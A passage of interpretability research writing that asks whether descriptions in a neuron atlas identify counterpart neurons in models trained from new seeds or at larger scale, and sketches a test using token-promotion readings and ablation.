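Matching neurons is much harder in a model trained from a new seed, because the neuron numbers no longer correspond. Nobody seems to have tested whether the descriptions in a neuron atlas identify counterparts in such a model. The nearest evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues' work on universal neurons, which found close matches for only about 1% to 4% of neurons in older models. De Varda and colleagues found that residual stream coordinates also recur only partially, and suggest that some may inherit their tuning from MLP neurons that recur.

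The figures for universal neurons, compared with Cammarata's 90%, suggest that a neuron can be interpretable without having a counterpart in other models. But they may understate how many neurons have counterparts, because Gurnee and colleagues compared activations on all tokens, including the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues found matter little. Matching neurons by their strong activations alone might find more.

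A researcher could test this using output readings. Two models with the same vocabulary both have a token for "John", so she could look for neurons in the second model that promote that token. The counterpart might be in a different layer, but this should matter less if outputs keep roughly the same meaning across layers. She could then check whether the neuron fires on both the password cracker and the Gospel, which she didn't use in the search, and ablate the neurons in both models to compare the effects.

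There also seems to be no direct test of whether entries carry over to the next model, whose size, training data and vocabulary may all be different. The six groups in the Texas circuit suggest that some functions recur across quite different models, but they don't show that any single neuron does. If Cammarata is right about growth, many entries probably won't carry over one to one. An entry for "cars" in a small model might correspond to a dozen neurons in a larger one, each for a different kind of car.
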